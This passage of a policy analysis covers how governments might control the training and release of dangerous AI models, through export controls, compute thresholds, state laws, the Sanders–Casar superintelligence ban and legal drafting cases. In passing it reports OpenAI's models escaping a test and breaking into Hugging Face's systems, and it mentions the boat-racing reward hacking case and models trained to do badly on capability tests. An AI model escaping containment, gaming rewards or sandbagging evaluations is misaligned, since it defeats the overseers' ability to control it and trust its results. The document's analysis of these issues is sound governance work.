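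After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to act, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

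It was also unclear how officials reached the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The administration then developed a framework for future releases, but had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

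### What remains after publication

Export controls can do much less about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, chips and rented computing are obvious candidates. But if remote use does not count as an export, a company barred from buying advanced chips may still be able to use them over the internet.

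The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close that gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items it controls. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. The bill suggests that many in Congress doubted BIS already had this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that a hosted model is an item the regulations cover.

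A Chinese draft of 16 October 2026 would control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The US Commerce Department's June order restricted that kind of use. The Chinese rule would be easier to follow, because a company knows where it has installed its model but often doesn't know who is using it.

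The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, much as American law does. Other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If that licensing covers the first publication of new weights, Chinese officials could examine a model like Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. American export law provides no such opportunity because it doesn't treat posting a file publicly as an export.

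## Rules on training a dangerous model at all

Export controls and release rules take effect when a finished model is about to leave its developer, but a model can do harm before then. A thief can copy the weights, an employee can leak them, or the developer can misuse the model. No rule on release or export would have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping a test and breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

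According to *The Closing Window*, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight processors, a company that trained its model on 100,000 could run 12,500 copies on the same machines as soon as training finished. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. Such a developer could also use the copies to design a more capable successor without anyone outside the company knowing.

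Before a model is trained, nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. A regulator who acts at that stage has to rely on something measurable, such as the planned amount of computing power or the developer's budget, and will sometimes stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

### Guarding the finished weights

A lawmaker can instead allow the training and require the developer to protect the model's weights. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief with a connection that carries a billion bits a second could copy that in a little over two hours. If the developer limited traffic leaving the machines that store the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take about nine days, and someone might notice. But the thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights first, and the limit wouldn't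 stop an employee from carrying them out on a disk.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes requiring large developers to protect their model weights from employees as well as outsiders, test their defences regularly and report any theft to a government agency within 15 days. These duties would hardly slow research, and they make sense even to someone who would never ban a training run. However, they wouldn't stop a company from misusing its own model.

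### Where the computing thresholds stand

A computing threshold applies a rule to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. It is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate that number before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations, so the notice may arrive before training ends.

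California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations used in training. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how lawmakers replaced the cost test with California's two-level scheme. The governor signed the changes in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

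If 10,000 processors each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would reach the 10²⁵ threshold in 29 days and the 10²⁶ threshold in about 290.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
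| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as California's | Similar to California's | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Testing, outside evaluation, security, regular risk reports | No, but an agency or court could block deployment |
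| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Superintelligence, or any listed "precursor" trait | File plans before development, get approval before deployment | Yes |

### Reporting a danger and preventing it

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and what they found. The EU's Act requires similar disclosures to regulators instead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If Larch reported that its next model might help somebody cause a catastrophe, SB 53 alone would not stop Larch from training it.

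The state can penalise a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety plan. The maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which most of the duties begin. Legislators dropped mandatory independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions, according to a California Assembly analysis. A state department must recommend any updates each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

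New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the state gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, so New York may be able to adapt its law faster than California can.

Reporting laws are still useful, because no government can stop a training run it doesn't know about. But Anthropic, which supported these state laws, now argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Under its framework, an agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. None of the listed remedies would stop training. The framework mentions "internal deployment" elsewhere, so a deployment ban might cover a company's internal use, but this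 is unclear. Anthropic's business depends on training new models, so it has an obvious interest in remedies that don't restrict training.

A federal bill from September 2025 would impose much heavier penalties. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the bill, which would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory and fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day. A developer that refused for a year would pay at least $365 million, roughly what it costs to train a leading model.

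A licence for training would go further, because the developer could not start without approval. Officials would have to judge a plan for a model that does not exist yet, though they could reduce this problem by licensing the run in stages and testing the partly trained model before each new stage. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a cruder control in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Inspectors could easily detect construction, but the moratorium wouldn't prevent training in existing data centres.

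### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban the most capable AI systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary dated before the bill's text, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Press reports on the later text describe a ban on systems that exceed human ability, which would permit systems that only match it.

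The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

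The most contested part concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed traits, and that the ban covers internal use. The traits include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, bypass restrictions to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions.

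Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors' press release says that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Based on the wording described, the objection seems right. A chatbot that bluffs in a card game deceives a human, and GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox patches into working attacks. Because the bill covers possession, anyone with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 might hold a banned system. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to recklessness as well as intent.

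The sponsors might answer that they want to change existing systems, and in their summary the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company can try to remove them from a model it hosts, but nobody can remove them from copies that people have already downloaded. A rule based on a narrower trait, such as doing a measured share of AI research without human help, would exclude the chatbot but could still cover the systems that most worry the sponsors.

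Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar said in November that the next Congress should make a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, a priority. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

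### How long a fixed threshold lasts

A computing threshold is easier to apply than a list of traits, but it goes out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that now takes C operations drops below a threshold of T after

t = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log r years.

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes 10²⁷ operations.

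| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until it drops below 10²⁶ | Years until it drops below 10²⁵ | Years until one home graphics card could do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The last column uses the home card from the fine-tuning example, which performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. This column is only an illustration, because it assumes that the trend continues for years and ignores the card's limited memory. The first two columns are more worrying for a legislature, since a bill can easily take a year to pass.

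A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it's unclear by how much. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ should fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate and to 4.6 × 10²⁰ at the fastest. The lower of these is less than a thousandth of the computation needed to train the 8-billion-weight model in the fine-tuning example, and it would cover many people who train harmless models by older, less efficient methods. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually work better, though a developer can't measure capabilities before training.

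Training also accounts for only part of a model's capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave better answers when it had more computing time for each question. Its smaller successor o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although its training probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Counting the operations is also hard, because a developer may restart a failed run from a saved copy or use one model to write training text for another, and a statute has to specify whether that work counts.

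Distillation, or training on another model's output, also lets a developer copy much of a stronger model's ability with little compute. Suppose Larch trains a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens written by a model with 500 billion. The training takes 4.8 × 10²² operations by the formula for the EU's modifier rule. Writing the text takes about two operations per weight for each token, which adds another 10²⁴ operations. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold. The small model wouldn't learn everything the large one can do, but it might learn a narrow skill well.

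As first signed, the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. California's law doesn't mention distilled models explicitly. A provider can look for signs that customers are distilling a hosted model, such as suspiciously many prompts, but it can't see anyone distilling a copy they have downloaded. Controlling who can create a capable model therefore depends partly on controlling access to existing models.

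### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers and mostly drop thresholds for models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to this year. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

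Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or let a rival country steal a new training method. It may own a highly capable model without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and the two may be dangerous only in combination. A regulator who examines the whole company can notice these dangers. Legislators can also follow research budgets more easily than training methods, and rules that apply only above a high spending threshold spare start-ups.

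A small developer can train a dangerous model without reaching a spending limit. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for R1's base model would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. Its whole research budget must have been larger, but a company could do similar work for far less than $1 billion. A spending limit also wouldn't cover someone who steals weights. Like thresholds, any fixed budget will miss more of the dangerous work as efficiency improves. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a spending limit would need revision less often than thresholds, which is plausible while the leading models remain extremely expensive.

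California, New York and Anthropic combine both tests, so most duties apply only to a large company with a large model. This spares small firms, but it also exempts a rich company whose dangerous model took little computing. Requiring either condition instead of both would cover such companies, but it would also cover more harmless developers. That seems acceptable for duties as light as publishing a safety plan.

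### What stopping every large run would require

To stop anyone from training a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor chips as well as companies. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the measures a worldwide halt might need and rate how ready each is. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for such a halt.

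| Ready to use | Needs significant work | No working prototype, or important details undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of chips | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Inspecting data centres | Protecting weights against theft | Chips or software that enforce limits on use |
| Shutting down chip factories verifiably | Defining which research to prohibit | Monitoring home computers |

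These preliminary ratings suggest that governments could carry out a crude halt sooner than a selective one. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre is off, but it is harder to prove that a running one is being used only to answer customers' questions and not to train a new model. *The Closing Window*, a later paper by Barnett, treats unplugging the chips as a last resort because it would also end the benefits of existing AI.

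Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only dozens of factories make the most advanced chips, and rival countries could check from outside that the factories had closed. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That looks optimistic, because if the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, developers with a fixed stock of chips gain as much each year as they would from tripling that stock.

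The August 2026 plan in *The Closing Window* would have governments ban training above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments would also inspect each other under a system somewhat like nuclear inspections. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

The paper identifies 15 developments that could make such a plan unworkable. Governments could persuade a country that refuses inspections to accept them, but they would struggle to recover chips scattered across many owners and could almost never undo a discovery about efficient training. Developers are also learning to train one model across many clusters connected by the internet, each of which might be too small to attract an inspector.

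Because nobody can tell in advance when restraint will become impossible, Barnett recommends preparing now by requiring new chips to report their location, selling small customers remote access instead of chips, and keeping chip-making concentrated in few places. The same uncertainty could justify early action at almost any date, so the argument depends on whether the preparations impose little burden. Tracking new chips probably would impose little, but limiting sales would be harder on a university or hospital that wants its own machines.

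### The price for science and competition

Thresholds as high as California's place almost no burden on universities, which rarely have the money for such large runs. Restrictions on research would be much more burdensome. Barnett thinks governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without them, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. In the United States, a ban on publishing more efficient methods would also face the free-speech objection to classifying AI research. Such a ban would hold back useful models too, because a method that makes dangerous models cheaper to train usually makes useful ones cheaper as well.

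ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. A halt that left existing models in use would keep some of those gains, but patients waiting for treatments that only better models could find would be worse off.

The effect on competition depends on the rule. A threshold that exempts small companies helps them catch up, while an expensive licence protects companies that can afford it. Under a halt, companies with the best existing models could keep selling them, but a newcomer could not lawfully train a better one. Those companies could still lose their advantage if smaller developers matched their models with cheaper training runs below the threshold.

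The effect is harsher between countries. If only American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead of about three months would disappear by spring. It might last longer if those developers depend on distilling American models. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent unilateral ban.

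The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements, and *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections despite their distrust. But President Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Congress could write a ban that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one, but American companies could keep training for as long as China refused.

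## Writing the rule and testing it on hard cases

A single extra clause would delay an American ban on training until China adopts one too. Whether a rule controls creation or dissemination, much of its effect depends on small pieces of wording like this, and older technology laws show how easily the wording goes wrong.

### Defining the dangerous thing

A drafter can define a forbidden model by its purpose, by what it can do in tests, or by a proxy. A proxy is something easy to measure that tends to accompany the danger, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model.

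Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act defines models by their purpose, covering those "made or adapted" for use in creating abuse images. This excludes ordinary models, but it relies on evidence that a careful seller can remove by deleting the sample pictures and renaming the file. A regulator would see that sellers were doing this if the same files kept reappearing under blander names.

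A definition based on capability doesn't depend on how anyone describes the model. But developers who know the test can train a model to do badly on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that measurements become less accurate once people have a reason to optimise for them, and argues for oversight that can detect when its tests are losing accuracy. A regulator could do this by keeping some test questions secret. If models do badly on the published questions but well on the secret ones, the published ones no longer measure the danger. Scores that cluster just below the legal limit would be another warning sign.

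### How a proxy drifts from its purpose

Proxies are the easiest definitions to apply, but they also go wrong soonest. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the race. It learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

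Drafters accept that a rule will not match its purpose exactly. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour bans some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely.

The mismatch can become severe when legislators assume a particular technology will prevail. In 1992 Congress required royalties on digital recording equipment because it expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes, which never happened. The law's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a court ruled that the law didn't apply because the Rio copied its files from a computer. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined driverless cars so broadly that the definition included many new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature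 had to replace the law.

Even a well-chosen numerical limit goes out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. By the end of 2000 officials had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million, equivalent to doubling it about once a year. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept using this measure until 2006. Companies also design products around a limit. After the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. Commerce took a year to extend the rule to the modified versions.

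The article also calls the Digital Millennium Copyright Act misspecified, because its drafters had physical decoding devices in mind and courts applied it to programs. That example is less convincing, because if Congress had written only about devices, people distributing DeCSS would have escaped the law as easily as the maker of the Rio escaped the 1992 law.

A computing threshold for AI misses more dangerous models as training improves and catches more harmless developers as computing gets cheaper. An agency should also test a sample of the models below the threshold, or it will never find the dangerous ones among them. The threshold's errors do less harm if it only determines which models the agency tests, and the test results determine what happens next. The threshold can also vary with the danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold a thousand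 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that judges can interpret unclear words in light of that purpose. It concedes that there is little evidence on how well this works. A purpose clause probably has the least effect in criminal law, because American courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

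### Knowledge, exemptions and hosts

If the law requires a criminal purpose, Dana goes free unless prosecutors can show that she wanted people to misuse her model. If it requires only that she should have foreseen misuse, many honest researchers are guilty too. A sensible compromise is to require proof that the defendant knew what the file was when it has almost no lawful use, and that she intended to commit a crime when it has many. If this standard is too hard to meet, a government can tell from prosecutors' records, because they will drop cases or bring other charges. It can learn that the standard is too easy to meet only by asking the honest people who quietly gave up their work.

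Exemptions for testers and researchers can depend on credentials or on purpose, as the reforms of hacking law showed. Drafters more easily forget the people who help victims. Ruth may need to keep Colin's picture as evidence, and her lawyer, a helpline worker and a friend who saves the chat for her may all hold copies. An exemption limited to approved organisations would leave out the friend. A better one would cover anyone who keeps a picture to report it, prove an offence or get it removed. The exemption for passing it on should be narrower, covering only the police, lawyers, courts, platforms and support services. Otherwise, Colin could claim that he sent the picture round the office to warn people.

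The main danger for hosts is being held liable for material they don't know is harmful. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law let the city convict him without proving that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing such liability would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books as well. A site that hosts models is in a harder position, since it would learn nothing from reading a file of weights. Requiring the site to act only after it receives a specific complaint avoids this problem. A regulator could check whether the site still removes too much by sending complaints about harmless files and counting how many it takes down.

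### Enforcement and review

Criminal offences need the narrowest wording. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main hacking law, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond the user's permission. Read literally, it criminalises breaking a website's terms of service or using an office computer for personal business. Prosecutors charged several people for such conduct before courts narrowed the law's meaning. Civil fines suit companies, which have money and keep records, but would barely deter a hobbyist with no savings. Licensing suits a few large developers who can't easily hide. Long queues and abandoned applications would show that a licensing office is failing.

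Legislatures often order agencies to review their rules on fixed dates, but agencies tend to treat these reviews as paperwork. A statute could also require a review whenever testers find a model below the threshold that is as dangerous as those above it. The agency would then have to act quickly. American agencies normally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. They can sometimes skip these steps, and Commerce's 2023 rule on Nvidia's modified chips took effect in less than a week. But an agency that can change a limit that quickly could do so to block a developer it dislikes. Applying changes only to models submitted afterwards would prevent this, though a dangerous model already under review would be judged by the old limit.

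### What a release licence needs if weights may be speech

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the safeguards that a film-licensing system needs. Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the procedure made the censors' decisions too hard to challenge. An exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to sue, persuade a judge that the film was lawful and keep it off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final victory after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case.

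The Court held that the censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, specified period. Any ban before the final ruling may only keep things as they are, for the shortest fixed period needed for a sound decision, and that ruling must come promptly. The Court didn't set a number of days, but it pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books that required a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end.

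These time limits are harder to apply to weights, because nobody can recall them after release. If a censor misses the deadline for an obscene film, prosecutors can still stop later showings. Yet treating an agency's silence as a refusal would repeat Maryland's mistake. A statute could instead let the agency ask a judge for one short extension, with evidence that it needs more time. Kimi K3's testers needed only about a week for a preliminary assessment, so a month seems realistic for hacking tests, though biology tests may take longer.

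If model weights are speech, the government would also have a heavier burden than a film censor. A censor only has to prove that a film is obscene, because obscenity has no First Amendment protection. No such exception exists for dangerous weights, so the government would have to prove the danger and then satisfy whichever level of scrutiny the court applied.

Mark and Scher think a licence needs none of these safeguards if a court finds it content-neutral, but they warn that a judge may see tests of a model's answers as tests of content. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* expects a limit on transmitting weights to survive a First Amendment challenge, as similar limits on source code repeatedly have. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the federal government has a narrow path to regulating open-weight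 models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses weights, whether or not weights are speech. *Freedman* gives a strong reason to agree. The Supreme Court let Freedman challenge the whole licensing scheme although he had never applied for a licence, and said that it would not matter if a better law could have banned what he did. So if Congress left out the safeguards and a court later decided that weights are speech, a developer that had published a dangerous model without applying for a licence might go unpunished. Including the safeguards would take some of the agency's time and lawyers, and would rule out open-ended orders like the one against Anthropic in June 2026. Conner calls the administration's later framework a de facto licensing system, so the same argument would apply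 to it wherever it covers weights.

### Three model rules

The following rules are illustrations for an imaginary American statute. They are first drafts, with faults that the hard cases bring out.

> *Illustration: outputs.* (1) It is an offence to intentionally make, share or threaten to share a realistic intimate image of an identifiable adult, knowing that the adult does not consent or ignoring an obvious risk that they do not. (2) The maximum sentence is six months for making the image and two years for sharing or threatening to share it. (3) A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a complaint that identifies it.

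> *Illustrative rule for fine-tunes.* (1) It is an offence to make or supply a model if a reasonable person would think it had been modified mainly to produce images banned by the output rule or to break into computers. (2) Supplying a model includes storing it for others to download.

> *Illustration: weights.* (1) A developer based in this country needs a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. (2) Within 30 days of an application, the agency must grant the licence or ask a court to bar publication. The agency must prove that the model, once testers have tried to remove its safeguards, could give an untrained person substantial help in causing mass deaths. (3) The court must rule within 30 days, and the developer may not publish before then. (4) If a court finds that a published model meets the same test, everyone who holds a copy must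 delete it. (5) Breaches carry a civil fine.

| Case | Output rule | Fine-tune rule | Weights rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester makes a harmful fine-tune | Lawful, unless she makes pictures of people who have not consented | Guilty | Applies only if she publishes it |
| An academic keeps a copy of withdrawn weights | Does not apply | Does not apply to possession | Must delete them or pay a fine |
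| A host did not know what it stored | No duty until someone complains | Guilty | Must delete withdrawn weights, even if it has not heard of the ruling |
| A foreign developer publishes abroad | Does not apply | Perhaps guilty, but out of reach | Does not apply |
| A user generates a picture but never shares it | Guilty | Does not apply to use | Does not apply |

### The tester and the academic

Suppose the tester builds a hacking tool from Larch's model to learn how easily a criminal could do the same. A reasonable person looking at the file would think it was for breaking into computers, so she is guilty. The rule should therefore exempt anyone who makes a model to measure or reduce its dangers, provided they keep it on secured machines and file a dated plan with the regulator before starting. Filing a plan is quicker than waiting for permission, which Britain's scheme for testing abuse-image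 safeguards requires, and a student can do it. A criminal can file a plan too, and the regulator may discover the lie only after an attack. But investigators could check the plan against the computer's logs, which they couldn't do if a defendant first mentioned research after being arrested.

The weights rule could also affect the tester. Her fine-tune incorporates all the training that went into Larch's model, so she would arguably need a licence to publish it, as would anyone who publishes a harmless fine-tune of a large model. The licence for the original should therefore cover later versions, except those that the fine-tune rule bans. This would allow a modification that makes the model more dangerous than the agency's testers managed to make it, as long as it wasn't designed for image abuse or hacking.

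The academic downloaded a model lawfully and published papers about it. Two years later, a court orders everyone to delete it. If she obeys, nobody can check her results or use her copy to study what made the model dangerous. The order would mostly remove copies from people like her, because criminals will ignore it. The statute could let her register the copy and keep it on an offline computer, much as American laboratories register plague bacteria. Inspections would cost money, small universities might give up their copies, and a thief who obtained the register would know where to look. For a model that could help start an epidemic, the agency might reasonably allow only a few well-guarded laboratories to keep copies. Other academics would have to travel to one of them or abandon the work.

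### The host that did not know

The fine-tune rule makes a site guilty as soon as someone uploads a forbidden model, which gives the site the incentive that worried the Court in *Smith*. Requiring actual knowledge would solve that problem but reward a site for never checking what it hosts. A better version would make the site liable if it knows what the file is, or if it keeps the file for more than 48 hours after receiving a complaint that identifies it and gives reasons. The site should also have to remove exact copies and let the uploader appeal. Even under this version, a forbidden model would stay available until somebody noticed it, and slightly altered copies would need new complaints.

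Withdrawn weights need a shorter deadline. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, a 48-hour delay would allow about 200,000 more downloads. A court examines the model before ordering withdrawal, so the site has nothing left to judge, and the rule could reasonably require it to act within a few hours of receiving notice. Even small sites would then need someone on call at night.

### The foreign developer

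The weights rule applies only to developers based in the United States. A court could therefore bar Larch from publishing a model while a foreign company's equally dangerous one remained available on an American download site. The statute could let the agency seek an order against the site, but the site may not bother to defend a foreign company's file. The Supreme Court noticed a similar weakness in film censorship, where a local cinema might not think a single picture was worth a long lawsuit. The statute should therefore also let the developer and American users contest the order. This would make cases slower and more expensive, and the order would still not stop people from downloading the model from abroad.

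Another fix is to let Larch publish if an equally dangerous model is already easy to obtain. This would remove the unfairness to Larch, but a single foreign release could then lift the restriction on every American developer. The court should at least have to find that Larch's release would add little to the danger, based on how many people can run the foreign model and whether American sites still carry it. Judges would need expert help to decide that, and 30 days might not be enough.

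### The user who never shares

Under the output rule, Colin is guilty as soon as he makes Ruth's picture. That seems right, but the police could use the offence as a pretext to search the computers of people they suspect of something else. The statute could forbid a search for this offence alone unless the police have specific evidence that the suspect has made such a picture of a real person, for example an account from someone who saw it. But then a man who makes pictures of fifty colleagues and tells nobody will probably never be caught.

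Colin might also argue that *Stanley v. Georgia* protects what he does at home. A court could answer that Stanley's films did not put an unwilling colleague into a sexual scene, but no Supreme Court decision settles this. The drafter should therefore put making and sharing in separate sections and state that each stands if a court strikes down the other. If judges rejected the ban on making the picture, the law would still protect Ruth once Colin sent it to the office chat, but she would have lost any chance of stopping him before that.
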